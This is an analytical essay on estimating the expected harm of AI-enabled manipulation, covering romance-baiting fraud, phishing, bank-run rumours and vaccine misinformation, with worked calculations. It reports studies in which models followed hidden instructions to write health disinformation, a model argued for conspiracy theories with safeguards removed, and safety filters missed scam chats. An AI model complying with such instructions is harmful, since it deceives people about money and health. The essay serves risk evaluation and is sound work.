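Both formulas subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, so the estimate depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind's framework specifies a baseline without generative AI in a footnote, and the company's experiments compared the model against one-sided information cards. A real gang without AI would probably employ people instead. The table shows how each baseline changes the estimate for the invented campaign. The success rates are also invented.

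| What the model replaces | Success rate without the model | Extra victims per campaign | Extra losses from 50 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact at all | 0% | 600 | $1.5 billion |
| Written material, like the cards | 0.5% | 500 | $1.25 billion |
| Human callers | 1% | 400 | $1 billion |
| An equally persuasive rival model | 3% | 0 | $0 |

Human callers are the baseline that best fits the footnote, because there would still be con artists without generative AI. The cards are a reasonable experimental control, but comparing the model with them probably overstates its advantage over existing methods. "No contact" is the right baseline only for a misuser who would not have tried without AI. The rival model is relevant only to residual risk.

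Skilled persuaders reduce the estimate only to the extent that misusers can hire them, so the human baseline also has to include how many campaigns people could run. If the gangs could hire enough callers for only 10 of the 50 campaigns, the model would add 28,000 victims and $1.4 billion in losses, more than in the comparison with cards.

A baseline without generative AI is also getting harder to observe. Fraudsters already use chatbots, so this year's fraud losses include some of the harm the evaluator is trying to measure, and using them as the baseline will underestimate what AI adds. The evaluator could use losses from before 2023 instead, but would then have to adjust for other changes since that time, such as faster bank transfers.

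### How errors combine

The $1 billion estimate for the invented campaign is the product of five uncertain factors, since $r$ and $s$ are fixed at 1. Suppose each factor has a 90% chance of lying between a third of the evaluator's best estimate and three times it. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, so the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve.

If all five factors were three times too high, the estimate would be 243 times too high. But independent errors partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the product is a factor of

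$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12.$$

The additional harm could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about $86 million to $12 billion.

The mean of this distribution is well above its median of $1 billion, because the harm can exceed the median by many billions but can fall below it by at most $1 billion. The standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is $\ln 3 / 1.645 \approx 0.67$, which gives $0.67 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 1.49$ for the product. The ratio of the mean to the median is then

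$$e^{1.49^2/2} \approx 3.$$

Expected harm is a mean, so the figure to compare with the severity bar is about $3 billion. Using the mean rather than the median can change the verdict. If the median were $400 million, the mean would be about $1.2 billion, which would exceed the low bar despite a 73% chance that the true figure was below it.

About 44% of the mean comes from the worst 5% of cases, which the evaluator usually knows least about. If those cases would require more gangs than exist, or more savings than people have, the evaluator should cut off the distribution at a realistic maximum.

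The assumption that the factors are independent is convenient but probably false. A more persuasive model would raise the success rate and attract more gangs, so an error in one factor would tend to come with an error in the other. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.3 (on the logarithmic scale), the 90% range would widen from a factor of 12 to a factor of 38, and the mean would be nearly 12 times the median. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers. They also warn that it probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme outcomes, and recommend modelling these separately.

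### Simulation, experts and sensitivity

The square-root shortcut works only for independent lognormal factors. In other cases, evaluators use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The average result is the expected harm, and the share of results above $1 billion is the probability of passing the low bar. Simulation can also include the possibility that a model is worse than human callers and reduces the harm, which a lognormal distribution rules out.

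For quantities such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $a$ is the minimum, $m$ the most likely value and $b$ the maximum. If an expert thinks that 20 campaigns a year is most likely, but that there could be as few as 5 or as many as 200, the mean is 47.5. An evaluator who simply used the most likely value would lose more than half of the expected harm.

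Where data are missing, experts have to supply the ranges. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set of answers. The simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, which avoids combinations of assumptions that no single expert holds.

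In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, nine security experts did this for one ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. The researchers also had a language model simulate experts. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times higher.

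In the simulated experts' estimates, current AI also appeared to reduce expected losses in two of the nine scenarios. This was partly because the experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some extreme outcomes and lowered the mean. The same could easily happen in an estimate for manipulation, so an evaluator should check whether a fall in expected harm comes from lower best guesses or from narrower ranges.

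New evidence can then narrow these ranges. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Bayesian methods, which

 this 2025 paper presents as a formal way to combine experts' initial beliefs with limited data, such as the results of a new model evaluation. If experts first put the added probability at 2 percentage points and a better experiment then suggests 0.5, the revised estimate lies between the two, and closer to whichever is more certain.

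A sensitivity check shows which evidence is worth collecting. In the invented campaign, suppose the evaluator knows the number of campaigns to within a factor of 10 and each of the other four inputs to within a factor of 3. The harm is then known to within a factor of 24, with 90% confidence. Learning the exact success rate would narrow this to a factor of 20, and learning the exact number of campaigns would narrow it to a factor of 9. In that situation, a study of how fraud gangs operate would be more useful than another persuasion experiment.

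Murray and colleagues link their cyber estimates to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers can easily run on every new model. Manipulation has no good equivalent because counts of manipulative tactics don't reliably predict success. Evaluators therefore need new experiments with people for each model. Murray and colleagues believe their method can be extended to manipulation, but have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. They don't claim it can be extended to harms that build up through long chains of effects, which probably include a gradual loss of trust in elections.

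### Google's estimates for weapons and cyber attacks

Google DeepMind has gone further towards estimating harm in its other misuse domains. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it tried to estimate harm or expected harm in particular scenarios. It calls these estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, but considers them useful for ranking scenarios and indicating how much harm a model might add.

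For cyber attacks, it estimated what each phase of a past attack had cost and how much of that work AI could automate. It then used these estimates to interpret its capability tests and judge its safeguards.

Google DeepMind has published no comparable estimate for manipulation. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro describes types of harm and the choice of domains, and then the experiments. The company says its updated methods assess additional expected harm more directly than before, so it may have an internal estimate.

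Fraud and propaganda are old, and police, banks and researchers have recorded many cases, so a lack of history is a poor reason for not estimating the harm from manipulation. Google DeepMind gives that reason for not quantifying the risks of automated AI research, but those risks are new and abstract. It should be easier to estimate the harm from a pension fraud than from a biological attack.

The cost method would also suit manipulation. In the version of the invented campaign with 100 hours of conversation per person, human callers cost $60,000 per victim, more than the $50,000 each victim loses, while the model costs about $670. Comparing these costs accounts for both better persuasion and cheaper labour. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because costs require converting time, money and expertise into one unit, but they accept that costs may give a simpler measure of what AI adds.

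### The objection of false precision

A critic could object that multiplying seven guesses gives a result that looks like a measurement but is still a guess. Readers may remember "$1 billion" and forget the range around it, and an evaluator can reach a preferred verdict by adjusting a few inputs that nobody can check. The tenfold gap between human and simulated experts partly supports this objection. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact cyber figures to make decisions yet.

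The usual alternative to a numerical estimate is a panel of experts who conclude that a model does or does not threaten severe harm. Their conclusion depends on the same quantities, since nobody can judge the scale of a fraud without some idea of how many people it reaches and how much they lose. If the numbers are written down, a critic can at least object to an assumed 2% engagement rate and see how the estimate changes at 0.2%. The estimate can also be checked against what happens. If it implied that losses from pension fraud would rise tenfold and they stayed flat, the evaluator would have good reason to revise it, whereas a prediction of "substantial" harm could fit almost any outcome.

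Evaluators can reduce the danger by rounding heavily, always giving a range, and working backwards from the severity bar. In the invented case, they could ask whether gangs would plausibly run 50 campaigns a year, or 200 if the model is only as effective as Google's behaviour result suggests. Fraud experts can debate that question more usefully than a total in dollars.

Rough numbers are often good enough. If the central estimate were $10 million with a range of a factor of 12, even the top would be about $120 million, far below the low bar, and no reasonable adjustment would change the conclusion. If the range includes the bar, as it does in the invented campaign, the evaluator can't conclude from the calculation that the model is below the threshold, and should say so.

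The objection is strongest for rare events, because there is almost no data for estimating their probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that replaces exact probabilities with broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude. For the chemical plants, an evaluator might say that the model adds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 to the annual chance of a disaster, because an exact figure such as 0.4% would imply more precision than the data supports.

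## Finance: fraud and financial panic

Evaluators have better data on finance than on health or politics, because police and regulators already measure the harm in money. Fraudsters also profit directly from manipulating people, and some of the costliest frauds consist of long text conversations, which language models can produce cheaply.

The clearest example is romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering. A scammer strikes up a friendship or romance online, spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust, and recommends a cryptocurrency investment on a website the scammer's gang controls. The website displays fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw them, the gang demands invented taxes and fees, and then disappears.

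### What fraud costs now

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $8.65 billion of this and romance fraud for $929 million. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a victim whose online partner steered them into a fake fund could be counted under either. About $7.2 billion of the investment losses involved cryptocurrency. Romance-baiting probably makes up a substantial part of that, but the FBI doesn't count it separately.

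In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gives a lower total of $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025, including $7.9 billion from investment scams. The two totals can't be added because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. Figures outside the United States are rougher. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023.

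Most fraud victims don't report it. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported amount. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* instead multiplies the FBI's total for reported losses by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion for 2025.

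These multipliers are very uncertain. People aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion in losses for 2024, but the FTC estimated that they lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Much depends on whether someone who loses $200,000 is as likely to report it as someone who loses $200. If people report large losses more often, as seems likely, a multiplier based on the number of victims who don't report will overstate the unreported losses.

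### How much of it involves AI

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work as scammers. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% did the scripted work of contacting people and winning their trust. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period had used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. The main reason insiders gave was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

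Developers have found similar activity. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had closed accounts, apparently linked to a compound in Cambodia, that were used to translate and write messages for romance-baiting. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a Telegram bot that offered several AI models to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month. These reports show that criminals use the models, but developers see only what passes through their own systems and rarely know whether any victim sent money.

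The FBI began publishing losses for AI-related complaints with its 2025 figures. These losses came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. They included $632 million from investment fraud (7.3% of all investment fraud losses) and $19 million from romance fraud (2% of all romance fraud losses).

The label means only that a complaint mentions AI, so these shares may not reflect how often scammers used it. A victim might mention AI because a fund falsely claimed to trade with it, even if a human wrote every message. Most victims also can't tell whether a model helped write the messages they received. The interviews suggest that AI is involved in far more than 7% of romance-baiting, at least in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied.

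AI's involvement in a fraud also doesn't mean that AI caused the whole loss. If a gang would have taken $80,000 from a widow without AI and takes $100,000 with it, AI adds $20,000, but the whole $100,000 counts as AI-related. The blog beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost of "AI-enabled fraud" at $6.3 billion, which is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1. That estimate has both problems. The share of fraud that would not have happened without AI is unknown, and could be well below the share that involves AI.

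AI also helps scammers in ways that aren't manipulation. A model that translates a scammer's messages into Portuguese gives him access to Brazilian victims, but he still does the persuading. Google's threshold concerns a model's manipulative capabilities, so an evaluator should try to separate harm due to translation from harm due to a model winning people's trust.

### Experiments on trust and phishing

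Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win trust by itself. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The volunteers didn't know either partner was an AI. Both partners followed a friendly, platonic agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

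Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI significantly more than the human and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". The AI's request about the app had a 46% compliance rate, compared with 18% for the human's.

In groups of 22, those percentages are ten people for the AI and four for the humans. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the humans, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the observed one. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

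The human partners were university staff with six hours' training who chatted as part of their normal duties. Real scammers have months of practice and may be beaten if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that the staff probably performed worse than real scammers would. But the AI was already old by 2026 standards, and a gang could refine its system over thousands of conversations.

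Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than sending money. The researchers chose the task because romance-baiting victims often have to install a fake investment app. But in a real scam the victim then has to pay, and insiders said that gangs always give this last stage to their most skilled staff. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling it for now. If so, a model can supply more victims who trust the scammer, but the gang still needs enough senior scammers to persuade them to pay.

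Experiments on phishing use a single deceptive message instead of a relationship. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared personalised emails written by AI and by human experts, with 101 participants in four groups. The share of people who clicked the link was 54% for both the AI's and the experts' emails, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. It was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

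The AI therefore matched the experts, although groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a difference of 20 points in either direction. Its advantage is cost, because it automates the research an expert has to do for each target. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated personalised AI emails as slightly more realistic than another group rated ordinary phishing emails. People were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal.

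These results matter less for the manipulation threshold than the trust experiment does, because they concern clicks on single emails rather than financial losses or conversations. The FBI attributes only $216 million in losses directly to phishing, though phishing can be the first step in other crimes, including the fraudulent payment requests that cost businesses $3 billion in 2025.

### How far losses would have to rise

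Nobody has measured how much fraud AI adds, so we work backwards from the severity bars. The table shows the percentage by which investment and romance fraud losses would have to rise in a year to add $1 billion (the low bar) or $200 billion (the high bar). The last two rows adjust for under-reporting using general multipliers, which may not suit these two kinds of fraud.

| US losses in 2025 | Amount | Rise needed for the low bar | Rise needed for the high bar |
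|---|---|---|---|
| Romance fraud, reported | $0.93 billion | 108% | 21,500% |
| Investment fraud, reported | $8.65 billion | 12% | 2,300% |
| Both, reported | $9.58 billion | 10% | 2,100% |
| Both, multiplied by 7.1 | $68 billion | 1.5% | 290% |
| Both, multiplied by 16 | $153 billion | 0.7% | 130% |

Reported investment losses rose by about $2 billion in 2024 and again in 2025, so AI would only have to cause half of one year's increase to reach the low bar of $1 billion. That is equivalent to about 8,400 people each losing $118,500, the average for investment complaints in 2025.

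Between 2024 and 2025, the number of investment complaints rose by 52%, while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Total losses therefore seem to have grown because gangs found more victims, which is consistent with conversations becoming cheaper for gangs to run. But more advertising by gangs or better reporting by victims would produce the same pattern.

Strictly, the percentages should apply to losses in a world without generative AI. If AI already causes a tenth of reported losses from investment and romance fraud, those losses would be $8.6 billion without it, and they would need to rise 11.6% to reach the low bar. AI would then already be adding $958 million a year in reported losses alone, nearly enough to reach that bar.

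The trust experiment makes a rise of 10% look plausible. The AI obtained about two and a half times as many installations as the humans, an increase of 150%. Suppose the real increase in paying victims is only a fifth of that, or 30%. This is also more cautious than the result of Google's simulated investment task, where the odds of committing money rose by half. Suppose further that gangs responsible for half of cryptocurrency investment fraud let a model do the trust-building, and that a third of the extra losses never happen because banks intervene or because another gang would have robbed the same people. The additional harm is then

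$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 10\%$$

of existing losses. For the $7.2 billion that Americans reported, this is about $0.7 billion, just below the low bar. If true losses are 7.1 times as high, it is about $5 billion.

The multiplier of 7.1 is probably too high for this kind of fraud. It would put American losses alone at $51 billion a year. Gressel and colleagues cite evidence that scam-linked accounts worldwide laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, or about $19 billion a year. Investigators surely miss some accounts, but they would have to miss most of them for both figures to be right. A tenth of $19 billion is $1.9 billion, which is still above the low bar.

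All three inputs are guesses, and the additional harm could be close to zero if forced labour stays cheaper than AI or if gangs run short of senior scammers. But the expected harm is an average over all the possibilities, including those in which AI lets gangs run many more scams at once, an effect my inputs leave out. A model that could reliably build trust over several weeks seems more likely than not to pass the low bar through investment fraud.

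The increase in US cryptocurrency investment losses would fall short of the high bar of $200 billion even if every gang switched to AI and gained the full 150%, with no deductions. Losses would rise by about $77 billion using the multiplier of 7.1, or $173 billion using the multiplier of 16. Worldwide losses are larger, but the estimates are weak. Legis1, a website about the US Congress, quotes a figure of $442 billion for all scams in 2025 without giving its origin. If that figure is right, AI would have to increase losses from scams worldwide by 45% in one year to reach the high bar.

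### What banks and savings take off the estimate

Bank checks have a limited effect on these losses. In 2025, the FBI and banks froze 58% of the money in transfers that victims reported quickly enough, or $679 million out of $1.16 billion, but this was only about 3% of all reported losses. Most investment fraud runs through cryptocurrency, which is harder to recall than a bank transfer, and romance-baiting victims usually don't know there is anything to report. Of the 3,780 people the FBI warned about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% hadn't realised they were being scammed.

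The FBI estimates that these warnings saved the victims $226 million. One man was about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement account. Warnings like these could work equally well against a scam run by a model, since the money still has to reach a traceable account. Software that looks for suspicious conversations may be less useful. The three commercial safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the romance-baiting chats, because each message looked like ordinary friendliness.

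Savings limit how much each victim can lose, but they would hardly stop losses from reaching the low bar. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 or over reported losing more than $100,000 each, and many more people in the United States have that much in savings. Gangs would run short of new victims long before losses reached the high bar, which would require about 1.7 million extra victims at the current average loss for investment fraud, compared with 73,000 investment complaints in 2025.

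### Bank runs and market panic

Fraud has to be repeated for each victim, whereas a panic can spread by itself. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $10 billion, and has $1 billion in cash and $10 billion in sound loans. If it has to sell the loans quickly, it gets only 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $5 billion, the bank pays out its cash and sells half its loans for $4 billion. It then has $5 billion in loans and owes depositors $5 billion, so it can barely survive. If they withdraw any more, it can't repay everyone.

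A depositor who expects others to withdraw more than half of the money should therefore withdraw hers too, even if she knows that the loans are sound. Economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalized this problem in 1983. A misuser only has to convince enough people that others believe a bank is failing, whether or not they believe it themselves.

Panic is also much faster than fraud. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Scams such as romance baiting usually develop more slowly. Banks and police have weeks to notice a fraud campaign, but a central bank may have only a few hours to stop a run.

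The sums involved in a panic overstate the harm, however, because money that people withdraw isn't lost. If everyone in the example demanded their deposits, the bank would raise $9 billion, leaving depositors $1 billion short and wiping out the shareholders' $1 billion. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost about $136 billion. They recovered within minutes, and the lasting losses fell mainly on people who had sold while prices were down.

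False rumours have started bank runs without AI. In 2014 Bulgarians withdrew more than $500 million from First Investment Bank within hours after messages saying that it was in trouble. The government arranged emergency funding, and the bank survived. In 2019 a false rumour on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank in London to queue to empty their safe deposit boxes. Cases of a rumour alone destroying a sound bank in a rich country are hard to find. The run on Silicon Valley Bank came after it announced real losses.

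Research on bank runs gives some idea of who might respond. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri, in *Understanding Bank Runs* (2012), studied a run on an Indian bank and found that depositors were more likely to withdraw if others in their social network had done so, and less likely if they had been with the bank longer. J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues, in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), found that the more people had discussed a bank on Twitter before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the more stock market value that bank lost during the collapse. Heavy discussion may partly reflect real weaknesses in a bank, though the researchers tried to account for this.

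The closest test of whether AI could cause a bank run is a 2025 British study by Say No to Disinfo, a campaign group, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. They showed 500 bank customers false AI-generated stories about their bank, and about 60% said they would be likely to move their money. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, since moving a salary account is a nuisance and deposit insurance protects most customers. About 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insurance limit, far more than at an ordinary high-street bank.

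An illustrative calculation shows how panic compares with the severity bars. US regulators initially estimated that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank would cost their insurance fund about $20 billion. Suppose that false claims have a 0.5% chance of causing a failure of this size in a given year, and that AI doubles it to 1%. The additional expected harm is

$$0.005 \times \$20\ \text{billion} = \$100\ \text{million},$$

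a tenth of the low bar. To reach that bar, AI would have to add 5 percentage points to the annual risk, which is hard to believe given how rarely rumours have destroyed banks. On the second reading of Google's threshold, a loss far above the low bar becomes 0.5 percentage points more likely, and a regulator could reasonably consider that unacceptable. Reaching the high bar would take something like ten failures of this size at once.

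Most ways of causing a panic also fall outside a strict reading of Google's threshold, because someone who reads a false post or watches a forged video of a bank's chief executive never interacts with the model. A short, alarming rumour takes little skill to write, so the model's ability to persuade in conversation adds little. The estimate should include broadcast rumours only if it uses Google's broader description of the risk or the EU's Code of Practice.

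A strict evaluator still has to consider a panic spread through private conversations. A misuser could have a model contact thousands of depositors within an hour, pose as a worried fellow customer and answer each person's doubts, which human callers could not do that fast. Iyer and Puri's result suggests that personal contacts influence people more than strangers do, so the model would have to pass convincingly as an acquaintance. No experiment has tested whether a model can do this. The most dangerous targets would probably be the few hundred finance directors who control a bank's largest uninsured deposits, since ordinary customers have much less reason to withdraw their money.

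## Health: vaccination and treatment choices

No agency counts the people who die because somebody talked them out of a vaccine or a treatment, whereas police and regulators publish yearly totals for fraud. An evaluator therefore has to estimate this harm by combining medical statistics on how dangerous each choice is with evidence on how much a model could influence people's choices.

### From a changed belief to a death

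Refusing a vaccine harms a person only if they later catch the disease, so most people who refuse are unharmed. The danger grows when many people in one place refuse. In 2018, two babies in Samoa died after nurses mixed measles vaccine with the wrong liquid. The government suspended vaccination for months, activists spread fear of the vaccine, and coverage among infants fell to about a third. A measles outbreak that began in late 2019 killed 83 people, most of them young children, in a country of about 200,000. The death toll exceeds the low severity bar of 50, although the nurses' mistake probably did more than the activists to start the decline in coverage.

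Giving up treatment is far more dangerous for the person who does it. Skyler Johnson and colleagues, in *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (2018), studied 281 American patients who chose alternative medicine instead of standard treatment for cancers that had not spread to distant organs. About 55% were alive after five years, compared with 78% of similar patients who had standard treatment. That is roughly one extra death for every four patients, though the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

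Taking a harmful substance can kill within hours. In early 2020, methanol poisoning killed more than 700 people in Iran, where a rumour had spread that drinking alcohol protected against COVID-19.

Sellers of false cures have the plainest motive, which is money. One Florida family took in more than $1 million selling a bleach solution as a treatment for COVID-19, cancer and autism, before a court sent four of them to prison in 2023. Anti-vaccine movements want converts more than money, and some are large. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* mentions a group of around 250,000 members that used carrot emojis to hide its posts from moderation software. States have also tried to discredit each other's vaccines. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to cast doubt on China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines during the pandemic.

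### Exposure times persuasion

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made the best-known estimate of how far online content has reduced vaccination, in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024). They reasoned that content does widespread harm only if many people see it and it changes the minds of those who do. In simplified form, the average effect per Facebook user is

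$$I = \frac{1}{U}\sum_j v_j \tau_j,$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $v_j$ is the number of views of link $j$, and $\tau_j$ is the change in one viewer's intention to get vaccinated.

They measured $\tau$ in two survey experiments, described in VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single false claim lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. The only feature of a headline that consistently predicted its effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health. Once the researchers accounted for that, neither falsehood nor the source's reputation made a significant difference.

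MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links from the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each prediction by Facebook's viewing figures.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion total. They lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much, as CIDRAP's *Study* reports. The smaller figure is easy to check from the first experiment:

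$$\frac{8.7\ \text{million} \times 1.5}{233\ \text{million users}} \approx 0.06\ \text{points}.$$

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The headline was accurate, but nobody had established that the vaccine killed him.

The researchers estimated that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content. A fall of 2.28 points across 233 million users is 5.3 million people, so the estimate implies that somewhat more than half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. MIT Sloan describes the analysis as exploratory. Leaving out videos, photos and text posts lowers the estimate, but it may still be too high because multiplying by views assumes that a reader's tenth alarming headline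 affects her as much as her first. The 46-fold gap is also partly due to an effective safeguard, since Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people.

The study implies that AI may not add much harm through broadcast content, because journalists can already write alarming headlines and the hard part is getting 50 million people to see them. A strict reading of Google's threshold excludes broadcast content anyway. The study also implies that a misuser doesn't need lies. A model could frighten parents using only true stories of rare injuries, and an evaluator who counted false statements would not detect the manipulation.

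### Vaccine misinformation before chatbots

Sahil Loomba and colleagues ran an influential earlier experiment in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was generally available, and published it in 2021. They showed five misleading social media posts to people in Britain and the United States. The share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points in both countries, or just over one point per post, which is close to Allen's 1.5.

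Later work has mostly found small or undetectable effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which one true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's intentions. This doesn't contradict the Facebook study, because an effect of one or two points is hard to detect without many thousands of participants. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

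Evidence on actual vaccinations is weaker. A systematic review, *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, found four studies that linked misinformation to lower uptake, but places with more misinformation may differ in other ways that affect uptake. *Increasing vaccination intention in pandemic times* describes a dramatic fall in uptake in Italy after the media exaggerated the risk of blood clots from AstraZeneca's vaccine. But Italy had suspended the vaccine for several days, which must have frightened people too.

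### Conversations about vaccines and treatment

In most trials with language models, researchers have tried to increase vaccination, usually against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. Two groups talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A third read official health leaflets, and the fourth received nothing.

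Immediately afterwards, the chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations in its normal style and 0.33 in a shorter, chattier style, while the leaflets raised them by 0.53. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, and no group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received nothing. The researchers recruited fewer people than planned, so they could have missed small effects.

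*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* gives a similar result for 7,368 Americans in October 2025. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, raised parents' intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points out of 100 and daughters by 7.7. A government brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, which was not significantly different from the chatbot in either case. But the chatbot produced more changes of over 30 points. Someone misusing AI would care more about those large changes than about the average, since a parent who moves by two points will probably do what she was going to do anyway.

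A chatbot changed parents' behaviour in a Chinese trial. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,294 parents of schoolgirls access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks and compared them with 1,377 who had no access. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings; only 17 girls in the chatbot group and 1 in the other had received the vaccine. Parents' stated willingness hardly differed between the groups, so the chatbot seems to have worked more by helping willing parents act than by persuading unwilling ones. Nearly half of its users consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of the other parents.

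These results don't apply directly to attempts to stop vaccination. Parents who decide to vaccinate have to book an appointment, take their child to it and sometimes pay, while parents who decide against it don't have to do anything. A chatbot that fails to increase vaccination might therefore still reduce it, since a brief doubt on the day of the appointment would be enough to make a parent miss it. But the parent can usually make another appointment when the doubt fades.

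Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test this directly, and the nearest evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. If persuasion about health works similarly, the trials above give a rough idea of how far a model could push parents' intentions the other way. However, Wardle (2026) points out that research on AI and false beliefs has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude.

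*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. A random half of the patients booking with participating doctors could consult a chatbot before their visit. The chatbot encouraged tests more readily than it recommended particular medicines, apparently because only the latter exposes its developer to legal risk. Treatment shifted in the same direction as the advice. Nobody was trying to harm these patients, and their doctors could overrule the chatbot. But the result suggests that whoever controls a trusted medical chatbot can influence real care, which experiments on invented supplements could not establish.

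### Models told to give false advice

A misuser also needs a model that will follow harmful instructions. Natansh Modi and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with invented references. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 40% of the questions.

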